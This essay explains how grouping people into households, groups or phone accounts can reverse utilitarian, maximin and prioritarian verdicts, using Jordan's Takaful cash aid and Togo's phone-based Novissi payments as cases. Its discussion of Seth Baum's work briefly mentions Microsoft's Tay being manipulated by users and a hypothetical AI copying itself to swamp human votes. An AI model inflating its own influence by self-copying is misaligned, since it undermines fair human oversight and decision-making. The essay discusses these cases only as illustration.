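# How AI systems decide who counts as one affected party before they add up interests

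## How the choice of unit can reverse a welfare rule

Governments, hospitals and companies use software to make decisions that leave some people better off and others worse off, such as which applicants receive cash aid, who gets a donated liver, and which sellers appear at the top of a results page. Economists and philosophers have developed several general rules for such decisions. These rules rank the options using a list of numbers, one for each affected party. The utilitarian rule adds the numbers. The maximin rule uses only the lowest number. The prioritarian rule also adds the numbers, but first transforms them so that gains to the badly off count for more.

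These rules can only be applied to a list of those affected, and the same people can be listed individually or by household, account, demographic group or even years of life. An *affected party* is anyone whose life goes better or worse because of the decision. A *unit* is whatever gets one entry in the list. *Individuation* means deciding where one affected party ends and the next begins, and so how many there are. If every affected party has their own entry, the distinction between parties and units hardly matters. If several people share an entry, a rule's verdict can reverse even though nobody's welfare has changed. Designers rarely present their choice of unit as a moral one, so an outsider usually has to infer the unit from the data, the formula or the metric.

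### The rules

Write u₁, u₂, …, uₙ for the welfare levels of n units. The utilitarian rule chooses the option with the largest

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

An average version divides this sum by n, and applied economists mostly use that version. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) notes that, in practice, utilitarian analysis comes down to a population's mean utility. The two versions rank options identically when n is fixed, but can rank them differently when a choice affects how many people will ever exist.

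The maximin rule chooses the option with the largest

min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ).

Maximin compares outcomes only by their worst-off unit, so improvements for everyone else don't affect the ranking. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024), a paper about testing search engines and recommender systems, compares the lists (1, 0.9, 0.1) and (1, 0.8, 0.1). The first is better for one party and worse for nobody, yet maximin ranks them equally. Such ties are common because most systems fail completely on at least one query. When Diaz scored the entries to a 2021 retrieval competition by their worst query, 83% of them tied. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off unit, then the next, and so on.

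The prioritarian rule chooses the option with the largest

g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ),

where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave. That is the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*. Concavity means that g climbs ever more slowly, so that a gain of a given size counts for more at a low level of welfare than at a high one. The square root is a convenient choice of g. Raising someone from 1 to 4 adds one to the total of square roots, and so does raising someone from 4 to 9, though the latter takes five units of welfare and the former three.

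*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) describes alpha-fairness, a family of functions whose parameter α sets how much priority worse-off units get. Each unit's welfare u enters the sum as u^(1−α)/(1−α). Setting α to zero gives the utilitarian rule, setting it to one half gives the square root (doubled, which changes no ranking), and letting it grow without limit gives maximin. The exchange rate between a better-off party at level b and a worse-off party at level w is (b/w)^α. With the square root and parties at 9 and 1, the rate is three, so for very small transfers the total stays the same if the better-off party loses three times as much welfare as the worse-off party gains. At α = 1, the family yields the Nash rule, which chooses the option with the largest product of the units' welfare levels.

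### Before the rule runs

The *membership rule* determines who is on the list, and it can exclude people by age, residence, registration or date of birth. Somebody also has to decide what counts as one unit. If a unit holds several people, the *within-unit summary* combines their values into one number, such as the sum, mean or minimum. Each unit also needs a weight, which might be one, the number of its members, or something in between.

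The standard academic framework settles most of this by stipulation. Adler's *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* sets out a version in which every outcome is a list of the lifetime well-being of each individual in the population of interest. Each whole human life gets one entry, so there is nothing to summarise and no weight to choose. Someone still has to decide who belongs to that population.

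The study of how to decide who counts as one party before adding up interests is not an established research field and has no name. Work on it is scattered across the economics of households, the theory of voting districts and population ethics. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) offers the nearest thing to a shared vocabulary. Baum considers AI systems designed to act on society's combined ethical views, and divides their design into standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what the views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Baum argues that designers cannot leave these questions to the AI, because any procedure for answering them already contains an answer. For example, when men voted to give women the vote, someone had already decided that men would be the voters.

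Baum writes about people's views rather than their interests, and the scheme has no separate place for the question of what counts as one party, but the question still arises. Under standing, Baum worries that an AI that can copy itself could swamp the human population if every copy gets a say. Under aggregation, Baum discusses electoral districts and Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned from its exchanges with Twitter users until a persistent minority had taught it obscenities. Baum calls this a "vote early and often" principle and suggests that one vote per individual might have worked better. That would change the unit from the exchange to the person.

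Later work has kept to similar divisions. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, asks how people could rig each of the three steps, and notes that they could even alter the form of society through fertility policy or genocide. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish combining values within moral reasoning from combining different people's values, and argue that the latter cannot avoid deep normative commitments. Their stages of machine moral reasoning are evaluation, assessment and decision, and do not include drawing up the list of parties.

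### Two households, two policies

Two policies would affect a person who lives alone and a family of four. Policy X gives the person living alone a welfare level of 5 and the family members 9, 9, 9 and 1. Policy Y gives the person living alone 9 and each family member 4. One analyst counts the five people separately. Another counts each household once, at the mean welfare of its members, so the family's level is 7 under X and 4 under Y.

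| What the rule compares | Persons, X | Persons, Y | Households, X | Households, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 33 | 25 | 12 | 13 |
| Sum of square roots | 12.24 | 11 | 4.88 | 5 |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Product | 3,645 | 2,304 | 35 | 36 |

When the units change from persons to households, the utilitarian, prioritarian and Nash rules switch from selecting X to selecting Y, and maximin switches from Y to X.

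The reversals have different causes. The utilitarian ranking reverses because the household list gives each family member less weight than the single person. Moving from Y to X costs the single person 4 and brings the family 12 in total, a net gain, but the household list records the family's 12 as a rise of 3 in its mean, which is less than 4. Maximin reverses because the mean hides the family's worst-off member. The person at 1 is the worst off of anyone under either policy, but averaging that person with three relatives at 9 makes the single person, at 5, look like the worst-off party under X. Both the weighting and the averaging affect the prioritarian ranking.

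Leaving someone off the list can also reverse the result, even without any grouping. Suppose the family member who gets 1 under X is a baby whom nobody has registered. The people still on the list get 5, 9, 9 and 9 under X, and 9, 4, 4 and 4 under Y. The minimum is now 5 under X and 4 under Y, so maximin switches to X because the person X treats worst is no longer counted.

All of these rules satisfy *anonymity*, the requirement that swapping two units' names leaves the verdict unchanged. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, propose welfare functions of this kind as fairness measures for machine learning and include the requirement among their axioms, calling it symmetry. Anonymity guarantees equal treatment of units, which may not be individual people. If the single person at 5 under policy X changes places with the family member at 1, the list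 of persons still contains 1, 5, 9, 9 and 9, but the household means go from 5 and 7 to 1 and 8, and their sum drops from 12 to 9. Adding up household means is therefore anonymous between households but not between people. Trannoy (2003), in *About the Right Weight of the Social Welfare Function when Needs Differ*, makes this point formally. A welfare total can be written over households or over individuals, and each version satisfies anonymity with respect to its own entries.

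Under the household count, the verdict can also change when the family splits into two homes, even if everyone's welfare stays the same. Suppose two people at 9 under X live in one home, and the other two, at 9 and 1, live in the other. The household means are now 5, 9 and 5 under X, which sum to 19, and 9, 4 and 4 under Y, which sum to 17. The split returns the utilitarian verdict to X, and the prioritarian verdict too (7.47 against 7).

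### When grouping does no harm

Grouping can be harmless. A utilitarian verdict stays the same under any grouping if each unit is assigned the sum of its members' welfare, because the order of addition doesn't matter. The family counts as 28 under X and 16 under Y, so the totals are still 33 and 25. A maximin verdict stays the same if each unit is assigned its minimum, because the lowest household minimum is also the lowest individual level. Leximin requires every member's level, because when the worst off are tied it compares the next worst off. A prioritarian verdict stays the same if each unit is assigned the sum of its members' transformed values, which for the family under X is 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 10, and the rule then adds these sums without applying the square root again. A program that took the square root of a household's total welfare would treat four people at 4 as one person at 16.

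So the family's entry under X should be 28, 1 or 10, depending on the rule. A designer who stores a single figure per household has already partly chosen a rule, perhaps without noticing.

The most common repair is to keep the mean and weight it by household size. This works for the utilitarian, since four times 7 is 28. A weight well below four would also restore the verdict in this example. X has the higher sum once the family's mean is given more than four thirds the weight of the single person's entry, and the higher sum of square roots from a weight of about 1.18.

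It does not work for maximin, which pays no attention to weights. Four entries of 7 have the same minimum as one.

Size-weighting only partly works for the prioritarian. The weighted entry for the family is 4 × √7, or 10.58, but the true figure is 10. Size-weighting always overstates the figure for an unequal family, because the value of a concave function at the mean is at least as high as the mean of its values, and the two are equal only if everyone in the household fares alike. This error doesn't affect the choice between X and Y, since X wins anyway. But suppose a policy Z gives the single person 5 and each family member 6.5. The square-root sum over persons is 12.43 for Z and 12.24 for X, so a prioritarian should choose Z. With size-weighted means, X scores 12.82 and wins. To get the right answer from a weighted entry, one would have to enter the family at 6.25, the level that, if all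 four had it, would be worth as much to this prioritarian as 9, 9, 9 and 1, and that level can't be calculated from the mean alone.

Weights matter just as much for groups of strangers. Heidari and colleagues open with an example in which prediction model A gives each of five parties a benefit of 0.8, while model D gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Their measures rank D above A, which is reasonable because one party loses only 0.02 and the other four gain. They describe the five as "groups/individuals", and the ranking holds if they are individuals. But suppose they are groups, and the first contains 95% of the population, with the rest divided evenly among the other four. Mean benefit per person is then 0.80 under A and about 0.79 under D, and the square-root measure also ranks A above D.

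### The case for persons

The usual argument for giving each person one entry is that people are the ones who fare well or badly. A household has no experiences beyond those of the people in it. Under policy X, the household list records the family's level as 7, but three of its members are at 9 and one is at 1.

Philosophers call the underlying fact the separateness of persons. Different people live different lives, as *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (McKerlie, 1988) puts it, and each life consists of experiences that the others do not share. A painful visit to the dentist can be worth it to a patient who later enjoys healthy teeth. But if one person suffers the pain and another gets the healthy teeth, nothing has compensated the first. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats a whole society as if it were one person, free to trade losses for gains. Entering a family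 at its mean treats the family the same way.

If gains to one person cannot make good another's losses, the argument might rule out adding across persons altogether, whatever the units. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* defends this view. Its central case is a stagehand who collapses just before an opera begins. Helping the stagehand at once seems right no matter how many spectators must wait a few minutes, even if they outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. The paper explains this by comparing moral significance with other quantities. Body weight can be summed across people, but sprinting ability seemingly cannot. Two people who run a hundred metres in twenty and nineteen seconds do not have a joint ability that one could compare with Usain Bolt's. According to the paper, the moral significance of what happens to a person depends on complicated features of that person's point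 of view. So do curiosity and cleverness, which also do not appear to add up across people. The paper acknowledges a contrary intuition, that a thousand deaths can seem disastrous in a way that one death does not.

Others deny that separateness has this consequence. Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, argues that a theory can add up benefits, with priority for the worse off, and still respect the separateness of persons. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the separateness of persons*, considers several readings of the phrase and concludes that none gives a reason to reject aggregation. Rawls thought separateness supported egalitarianism and Robert Nozick thought it supported rights, so the premise evidently does not lead to one conclusion.

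The case for treating persons as the units does not depend on who is right about the rule. If welfare does add up across people, the sum should run over individuals. If it does not, a family's total of 28 is as suspect as a society's total of 33, and counting the family as one party only hides the addition of its members' welfare.

Economists have a more practical reason for counting individuals. Shorrocks (2004), in *Inequality and Welfare Evaluation of Heterogeneous Income Distributions*, bases the analysis on individuals chiefly because their number does not change when they regroup into households. He also defends what he calls the compensation principle: overall welfare should stay the same if someone's circumstances change but their standard of living does not. His example is a divorce after which higher incomes keep both partners at their old living standard. The family above that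 split into two homes is a similar case, and a count of household means violates the principle.

### The case for larger units

The best argument for using the household as the unit is that its members share some goods. Four people living together need only one boiler. In Trannoy's model, a family of n people with a budget y buys a private good, of which each member consumes an amount x, and a household good g that they all share. The budget constraint is nx + g = y, where g is counted once however many people use it. A member's share of the budget therefore doesn't show how well that member lives, so the household as a whole is the natural thing to measure.

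Economists handle this with equivalence scales, which give how much more income a larger household needs for the same standard of living. One common scale is the square root of the number of members, so a family of four needs twice as much as a single person. Another, the modified OECD scale, counts 1 for the first adult, 0.5 for each further adult and 0.3 for each child, for a total of 2.1 for a couple with two children. After dividing income by the scale, the analyst must still choose a weight for the household, and specialists disagree about which to use. Shorrocks concludes that the weight must always equal the number of members. The economist Udo Ebert uses the equivalence scale itself, so under the square-root scale a family of four has a weight of 2 instead of 4.

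The disagreement arises from two conflicting principles. Ebert's weights follow from what Shorrocks calls equity preference, the principle that welfare rises whenever income moves from someone with a higher standard of living to someone with a lower one. Shorrocks proves that, where people's needs differ, no welfare function that varies smoothly with income can satisfy both equity preference and the compensation principle. For welfare comparisons, he gives up equity preference because it takes no account of how much income it may cost to raise the living standard of someone with a severe disability.

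Critics object that Ebert's weights do not count everyone equally. Trannoy replies that they have misread the formula. If m is the scale for a family of n and v is the value of its adjusted income, the welfare of one member is (m/n) × v, and adding this over n members gives m × v. On this reading, Ebert's weights count every person once. I see no way to settle the dispute by arithmetic alone, because it depends on whether v measures how well a member of the household lives.

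Arithmetic alone cannot settle this, since it depends on whether v measures how well a member of the household actually lives.

*Inequality and welfare estimates using two alternative weighting schemes* (Bönke and Schröder, 2007) measured income inequality in 20 European countries both ways, using household data from 1999 and 2000. Weighting by size gave a lower Gini coefficient, the standard index of inequality, in every country except Poland and Russia. The differences were small (0.0042 for the United Kingdom under the square-root scale), but they made Switzerland and Poland swap places in the ranking, as did Ireland and Spain.

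Both schemes differ greatly from giving each household one entry. In Trannoy's model, the n members still have their own utility functions, and the household's total is the sum of their utilities. Shared consumption is a good reason to measure welfare by household but a much weaker reason to count by household.

Some claims seem to belong to groups. Each American state has two senators whatever its population, an arrangement from 1787 meant to protect the small states, and Baum points out that a strict rule of one vote per individual can expose minorities to the tyranny of the majority. Much work on algorithmic fairness also compares demographic groups, usually by the share of each group that a system selects. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) objects that these parity metrics count selections and rejections but ignore their effects on people's welfare, and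 it tests the metrics against a welfare function. A defender of groups can answer that a community may lose something that no member held individually, such as self-government. That may be so, but the loss presumably makes the members' lives worse, in which case a list of persons already includes it. An analyst who also lists the group needs a reason to count the loss twice.

The remaining argument is that designers often have no choice. Income surveys typically describe households, as Bönke and Schröder note, and a long list of parties also takes a lot of computation. Chen and Hooker's method for balancing fairness against efficiency may have to solve one optimisation problem per party, so in their health-care example they sort patients into 33 groups by disease and prognosis, and either everyone in a group gets the treatment or no one does. They are unusually open about this grouping. Their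 instructions include an explicit step for identifying the parties, they weight each group by its size, and they state the assumption that makes the grouping acceptable, namely that all members of a group receive roughly the same utility. Shorrocks assumes equal living standards within the family when he turns to household data. Researchers cannot test that assumption with household data, because a file with one mean per household would show 7 both for the family under policy X and for a family whose four members all live at 7.

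## Cash aid in Jordan and Togo: counting households and phone numbers

Agencies that give cash to poor people rarely have a direct measure of how well any one person lives, so they rank applicants using other records, such as a household's belongings or the calls made from a phone number. Jordan's main cash programme ranks households, while an emergency programme in Togo in 2020 and 2021 ranked SIM cards and tied each card to one adult.

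### Ranking households in Jordan

Jordan's National Aid Fund, the government's social assistance agency, launched a programme called Takaful in May 2019 with help from World Bank loans. In 2022 the Fund merged it with an older benefit into the Unified Cash Transfer programme, though many people still use the old name. In the first half of that year more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, according to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), which draws on 70 interviews and correspondence with the Fund and the Bank.

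The Fund first removes households that fail a fixed condition. The applicant must be a Jordanian citizen, for example, and a family cannot qualify if it owns a car under five years old or a business with at least 3,000 dinars in capital. The Fund then ranks the remaining households using 57 indicators, covering areas such as family size, housing, health, education, livestock and region, and enrols them from the poorest upwards until the places run out. Some indicators are debatable. Higher electricity use, for example, lowers a family's chances, although poor families often live in badly insulated flats that cost more to heat.

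Economists call this method a proxy means test. Many poor families have no payslips, so an agency estimates their income from facts that it can check. Statisticians start with a survey that recorded incomes and spending along with household characteristics (in Jordan, the survey of 2017–18). They work out how strongly each characteristic goes with income, and then apply the resulting weights to every applicant. Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, analysed the Fund's own records on 205,665 households and give the figure that determines the ranking:

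X = max(estimated income, reported income) / household size.

X is monthly income per person. The programme's budget put the cut-off at 119.2 dinars, and households below it qualified. The monthly payment starts at 40 dinars for a household of one and rises by 15 for each further member, up to 100. (The Fund gave Human Rights Watch a higher maximum of 136, which takes account of disability and old age.)

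Because the formula uses the higher of the two incomes, the estimate can replace the income a family reports. Unsuccessful applicants in Janz and Nimeh's main sample reported an average of 116 dinars per person, just under the cut-off, but their estimated income averaged 238. The gap is partly due to the sample, which includes only households whose estimate exceeded their reported income.

In the terms used earlier, the unit is the household and the within-unit summary is its mean income. This is an inference from the formula, as the Fund does not describe its method this way. Enrolling the poorest households first roughly matches leximin or a strongly prioritarian rule, provided X is a good measure of how well the people in a household live.

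X has an obvious weakness regardless of who counts as a household member. It divides income by the number of members without any equivalence scale, so it counts a baby as much as an adult and ignores what people save by sharing a kitchen. A family of six with 660 dinars qualifies because it has 110 per person, while someone living alone on 130 does not. Under the square-root scale, the family lives as well as a single person with about 269 dinars, more than twice what the person living alone has. Dividing by the number of members favours large families, which is probably one reason why successful households averaged 5.6 members and unsuccessful ones 3.2.

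Large families receive less per person under the payment schedule. A household of five gets 20 dinars per person a month, while a household of eight gets 12.50 because of the cap. If the same eight people counted as two households of four, they would receive a total of 170 dinars a month instead of 100.

### Who belongs to a Jordanian household

The Fund confirmed to Human Rights Watch that it counts only the Jordanian members of a household. It takes this number from the family book, a document that the state issues only to citizens and that lists the head of the family, the spouse and any unmarried children. Jordanian law lets a man pass his nationality to his wife and children, but a woman can do so only in narrow circumstances, such as when the father is stateless or unknown. A Jordanian woman, her Syrian husband and their three children therefore count as a household of one.

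Suppose the mother in such a family earns the minimum wage, which was 260 dinars a month in 2023, and nobody else has an income.

| Who counts as a member | Income per counted person | Under 119.2 dinars? | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five people | 52 | Yes | 100 |
| Only the Jordanian mother | 260 | No | 0 |

The table rests on an inference about how the Fund's statement about membership fits with the formula that Janz and Nimeh published. It also assumes that the estimated income is no higher than the reported one. On those assumptions, a family of five qualifies with a total income of up to 596 dinars if all five members are counted. If the family is counted as one person, it qualifies only if its total income is below 119.2 dinars, or about 24 per person. It then gets the minimum payment of 40 dinars, or 8 per person.

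The count also changes who appears to be worst off. If all five family members count, they are worse off than a bachelor with 100 dinars, and a rule that serves the poorest first would help them before him. If only the mother counts, the same rule would help him first. The unregistered baby caused the same kind of reversal in the two-household example, but here a nationality law keeps the missing people off the list.

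Compare a second family with the same income, in which the father is Jordanian and the mother is Syrian. Their three children are Jordanian, so at least four people count and X is at most 65. If the mother has taken her husband's nationality, all five count. The formula is anonymous between households, since it makes no difference which household comes first in the file. But exchanging the parents' nationalities is enough to multiply X by four or five. (The weights do favour households headed by women, all else equal, so the first family gains a little from its female head.)

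Human Rights Watch interviewed a woman in East Amman, whom it calls Fatima, whose Egyptian husband was seriously ill and died in 2022. They had four children and an income of 300 dinars. In 2020, an emergency version of the programme admitted families like hers, and Fatima received two or three payments of around 130 dinars. She believes that the Fund based the amount on four people, because her husband and one daughter lacked the right identity card. After that version ended, the Fund counted only her and rejected her three times. Counting one family member instead of all six raised the family's calculated income per person from 50 dinars to 300.

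Hiba, a 36-year-old Jordanian with a Syrian husband and three children, had a similar experience. Her family got two payments of 136 dinars in 2020 and nothing from the later programmes, though its circumstances had not improved. The government had changed the membership rule in December 2020, restricting the next round of emergency payments to Jordanian households.

A government with little money can argue that its own citizens come first. About a quarter of Jordan's population lived below the official poverty line in early 2022, and the Fund could not pay even all the Jordanian households that met its basic conditions. The Fund also pointed out that the Zakat Fund, an Islamic charity scheme, helps families of any nationality. Human Rights Watch replied that the scheme reaches few people and pays little.

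But the argument supports a limit on whom the state pays, and the formula also uses the count to estimate how poor the applicant is. A mother who feeds five people on 260 dinars does not have a living standard of 260. Even a government that cared only about citizens would want to divide by five to find out how this citizen lives. It could then pay her at the one-person rate of 40 dinars. That would still exclude her husband and children from the payment, a choice one can defend or attack, but the estimate of her own poverty would be right.

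The family book can also give a misleading household size when everyone in the family is Jordanian. Aseel, a factory worker in Amman, has had her own book since her divorce and is legally a household of one, although her brothers and sisters eat at her home and share her food budget.

### The replies, and what has changed since 2023

When Human Rights Watch presented its findings, the Fund replied that no single indicator would exclude a household, apart from a recent car or a business above the limit. This answer is weak for household size, though it may be fair for electricity use. Household size is one of the 57 indicators, but it is also the divisor, and dividing by one instead of five makes the result five times as large whatever the other indicators contribute.

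The World Bank described Takaful as among the most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programmes in Jordan, and as part of a wider move towards universal social protection. In an undated fact sheet, the Bank credits the transfers with lowering poverty by 1.4 percentage points in 2021. It also says that the government has revised the formula several times, and that applicants can see their scores, find out why they were rejected, and complain if the data are wrong. Fatima appealed, and the Fund upheld its decision without telling her why. A complaint about wrong data would not have helped her, because her record correctly showed one Jordanian member.

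The Bank was working with the Fund to refine the algorithm and expected to release an evaluation in July 2023. Neither organisation appears to have published it, and there is no sign that the citizens-only count has changed. In 2023 the Fund declined to give Human Rights Watch the full list of indicators and weights, saying these were internal and "constantly changing", but Janz and Nimeh have since set out the model used for the 2022 intake, along with the formula and the cut-off. They also report that until summer 2024 the Fund did not remove any household from the programme, even if its circumstances had improved substantially, so an early mistake in the ranking could last for years.

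The programme has grown, and so has the use of its data. According to the World Bank's *Resilient and Sustainable Social Protection Program (RSSP)* (2025), the transfers reached 190,000 households by April 2025, and the Bank is lending Jordan $400 million for further reforms. The plans include an "upgraded national welfare formula" to select 150,000 people for health insurance, and a social registry that covers 75% of the population. The World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) describes an earlier plan to extend the registry behind the cash transfers to five more services, including energy support and help for people with disabilities. Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* reported in January 2026 that the launch of the new registry had been delayed from the end of 2025 to June 2026.

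If these services reuse the citizens-only household size, a family that the cash programme misjudges will be misjudged for health insurance too. The World Bank's *Environmental and Social Systems Assessment (ESSA)* (2025) warns more generally that benefits could be unequal if the government does not refine the welfare formula accurately or apply it transparently.

Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to abandon the ranking and, in the meantime, to extend the programme to the foreign husbands and children of Jordanian women. In a discussion published by the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2024), one speaker argued that improving the algorithm would not help much, since even a technically perfect one would still carry out a flawed policy of ranking people by poverty. That seems too strong for this fault, because counting everyone who lives in the home would correct the estimate for Fatima's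 family while leaving the ranking in place.

### What a household ranking hides when everyone counts

Even a correct headcount gives only the household's average income per person, which doesn't show who in the household goes without. To find out how much that matters, researchers need to measure each person's deprivation.

*Most of Africa's Nutritionally Deprived Women and Children Are Not Found in Poor Households* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2019) used surveys from many African countries that record the height and weight of individual women and young children, along with the household's belongings and housing. A woman counted as underweight if her body mass index was below 18.5, and a child as undernourished if the child was much too short for their age or too light for their height. About three-quarters of the underweight women and undernourished children in sub-Saharan Africa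 lived outside the poorest 20% of households, and around half lived outside the poorest 40%.

If undernutrition were unrelated to household wealth, we would expect 80% of cases to fall outside the poorest fifth of households. A programme that covered everyone in that fifth would reach about 25% of the undernourished, while choosing a fifth of households by lottery would reach about 20%, so the elaborate ranking is only a small improvement.

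However, undernutrition is not the same as poverty. Infections and dirty water can leave a child thin even when the household shares food fairly, and some adults are thin without being deprived. The African figures show that household wealth is a poor guide to which individuals are undernourished, but not how much of the mismatch comes from unequal sharing inside the home.

*Sharing the Pie* (Brown, Calvi and Penglase, 2021) addresses that question more directly, with data from Bangladesh. Most household spending, such as rent, is hard to assign to one person, but some goods, such as the food on each person's plate, have an identifiable consumer. The paper uses a model to estimate each member's share of the whole budget from how spending on these goods varies with the household's total spending. It then compares each person's estimated consumption with the poverty line. A third of the individuals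 below the extreme poverty line lived in households that the usual per-person measure classed as non-poor.

This result is about consumption, which is much closer to what Jordan's formula is meant to capture, but it depends on the model's assumptions about how people's tastes are related. Household members may also need different amounts, so a small child who consumes less than an adult is not necessarily worse off. Neither study covers Jordan, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

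Suppose two Jordanian households of four apply to Takaful. In the first, everybody lives on 105 dinars a month. In the second, the members live on 200, 150, 100 and 50. The second household's mean is 125, which is above the cut-off, so the first gets 85 dinars a month and the second gets nothing. A maximin rule for persons would help the second household first, because the person on 50 is the worst off of the eight. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of people's incomes would find the choice almost even. If each household split the 85 dinars equally, the payment would raise that total by 3.96 in the first and 3.95 in the second. For a utilitarian who measures welfare by income, the two payments are equally good. None of these rules supports treating the households as differently as the cut-off does.

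The example assumes that household members split the payment equally, which might well be false. The Fund pays the head of the household, who under Jordanian law is the husband or father by default. If he is the one living on 200 dinars, the money may never reach the person living on 50. Human Rights Watch recommends paying individuals for this reason.

Household records also limit what evaluators can learn afterwards. Janz and Nimeh compared families just below the cut-off with families just above it, two years after the payments began. The registry recorded each household's income and assets, but employment only for its head. Families that received cash had lower income per person, by 11% on the estimated measure and about 40% on the reported one, but they were 37 percentage points more likely to have all their children enrolled in school. Part of the enrolment gap could be an artefact,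 because school records may have been more up to date for families in the programme. Schooling was one of the few outcomes for which the registry held information about people other than the head.

There is still a good case for targeting households, partly because it costs less than targeting individuals. Government databases fill in about 70% of a Takaful application automatically, and nearly all of that information is about a household or its property. To rank individuals by nutrition, the Fund would have to weigh and measure the members of several hundred thousand households. To rank them by consumption, it would need detailed food diaries, and applicants would soon learn which answers qualify them for aid.

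Shared goods such as heating are another reason, and parents usually spend a child's benefit on the child's behalf, whoever is named on the payment. A transfer to one underweight woman may also feed her whole family, so choosing recipients more precisely would not guarantee a more precise result.

An agency can pay individuals without ranking them, though. Human Rights Watch proposes universal benefits for children, old people and people with disabilities. It cites an estimate by the consultancy Development Pathways that a modest package would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, less than 1% of Jordan's GDP. Jordan budgeted 240 million for the Fund in 2023. Such a scheme needs a birth certificate or a medical assessment instead of an income estimate. It would reach a deprived child in a household whose average is adequate, but it would also pay for many children who lack nothing and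 miss a deprived woman of working age who has no disability. A country that wants its money to go only to the poorest will probably keep using the household as its unit for some time, because its data are about households.

### Togo's phone numbers

Togo had no comparable registry when the COVID-19 pandemic began. In 2020 its government set up Novissi, an emergency programme that took applications by phone and sent money to mobile accounts. The first payments went to people around the capital, Lomé. To reach poor rural areas, the government then worked with the charity GiveDirectly on a second phase, GiveDirectly-Novissi, which paid hundreds of thousands of people between November 2020 and August 2021. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) reports that this expansion was for the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons. Applicants registered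 with a SIM card, and a model estimated their consumption from the card's past calls and other phone use.

Each registration also needed a voter ID number. Aiken, Thakur and Blumenstock (2021), in *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo*, report that each SIM card could register only one voter ID, and that between 83% and 98% of Togolese adults had a voter ID. People whose phones could hold two SIM cards could register one person on each card. A woman who qualified received 8,170 CFA francs ($14.40) a month for five months, and a man received 7,000 ($12.34).

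Togo's programme used two different units, although it looks more individual than Jordan's because every payment belongs to a named adult. It identified each claimant by voter ID and estimated that person's poverty from a SIM card's records. The two units match only if each adult uses exactly one SIM card and nobody else uses it.

To measure how often that assumption fails, Aiken and her co-authors obtained the records of both Togolese phone companies from October 2020 to January 2021, which covered 1.51 billion calls and texts from 5.78 million phone numbers. Each record shows the number that made the call or sent the text and the identifier of the slot holding its SIM card. They counted a card as shared if it appeared in more than one slot within a month, and a slot as shared if it held more than one card. In October 2020, 22% of SIM cards and 7% of slots were shared. Among people who registered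 for the aid programme, the figures were 33% and 12%.

Sharing was more common among groups that an aid programme would particularly want to reach. Rural SIM cards were 10 percentage points more likely to be shared than urban ones, after adjusting for the number of calls and texts. People under 30 shared both cards and slots more than older people did. The slots that women used were 1.8 points more likely to be shared than men's, a relative difference of 17%, but women's SIM cards were no more likely to be shared.

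The programme could not pay everyone at once, so it randomly chose whom to pay first among the registrants who qualified in November and December 2020. Of these, 27,673 began receiving money immediately, and another 21,410 waited until the following May. Because assignment was random, a later difference between the groups should be an effect of the payments. In January 2021, the SIM cards of those already paid were 1.9 percentage points more likely to be shared than the cards of those still waiting (a relative increase of 8%), and their slots were 0.9 points more likely to be shared (12%). A second analysis, which followed the same cards from month to month, gave larger effects of 2.9 and 2.1 points. The effect did not differ significantly between men and women or between age groups.

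All these numbers measure the movement of SIM cards, which is only a rough sign of people sharing phones. If a family passes one phone around and never takes out the card, the records show one card in one slot. Aiken and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a substantial underestimate. They cite a 2009 survey in Kenya in which 85% of respondents used a phone but only 44% owned one. The figures can also overcount sharing, because moving a card between two slots of the same phone counts as sharing, and so would moving it to a newly bought phone. People who have just received cash are presumably more likely to buy a phone, which might explain part of the experimental result.

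A SIM card also does not reliably identify one person. Fieldworkers often saw households with one phone where the man owned the phone and its SIM cards but registered his wife's voter ID because women received more money. In such a home, the model would have estimated the woman's poverty from her husband's calls.

### Two adults with one card, one adult with two

Suppose that a woman and a man live together, and that the model classes any card they use as belonging to a poor person.

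| Who uses which cards | Voter IDs that can register | Monthly total in CFA francs |
|---|---|---|
| Woman and man with one SIM card | 1 | 8,170 |
| Woman and man with two SIM cards | 2 | 15,170 |
| Woman living alone with two SIM cards | 1 | 8,170 |

The couple with one card will do best to register the woman, and they then have 4,085 francs per adult. A second card brings them another 7,000 a month, or 35,000 over the five months, although neither person's needs have changed. The woman who lives alone gains nothing from her second card, because her voter ID can count only once. The ID therefore protects the programme against one person claiming twice, but it does nothing for two people who have only one card between them. (Online platforms, where one person may hold several accounts, face the first of these problems without a voter ID to solve it.)

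The poverty estimate can also be wrong. Two adults who share a SIM card produce a single record of both people's calls. If the model associates heavier phone use with higher consumption, which is plausible but depends on the details, the pair will look like one fairly well-off person and may get nothing. Someone who splits their calls between two cards will have two records with fewer calls on each, and may look poorer on both. If that person registers a relative on the second card, the relative's eligibility will depend on calls that someone else made.

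This scheme does not count children. Only adults have voter IDs, and the payment does not rise with family size, so two adults with two cards receive 15,170 francs whether they have no children or six. That is 7,585 francs per person in a family of two and about 1,900 in a family of eight. Jordan's formula has faults, but it pays larger families more.

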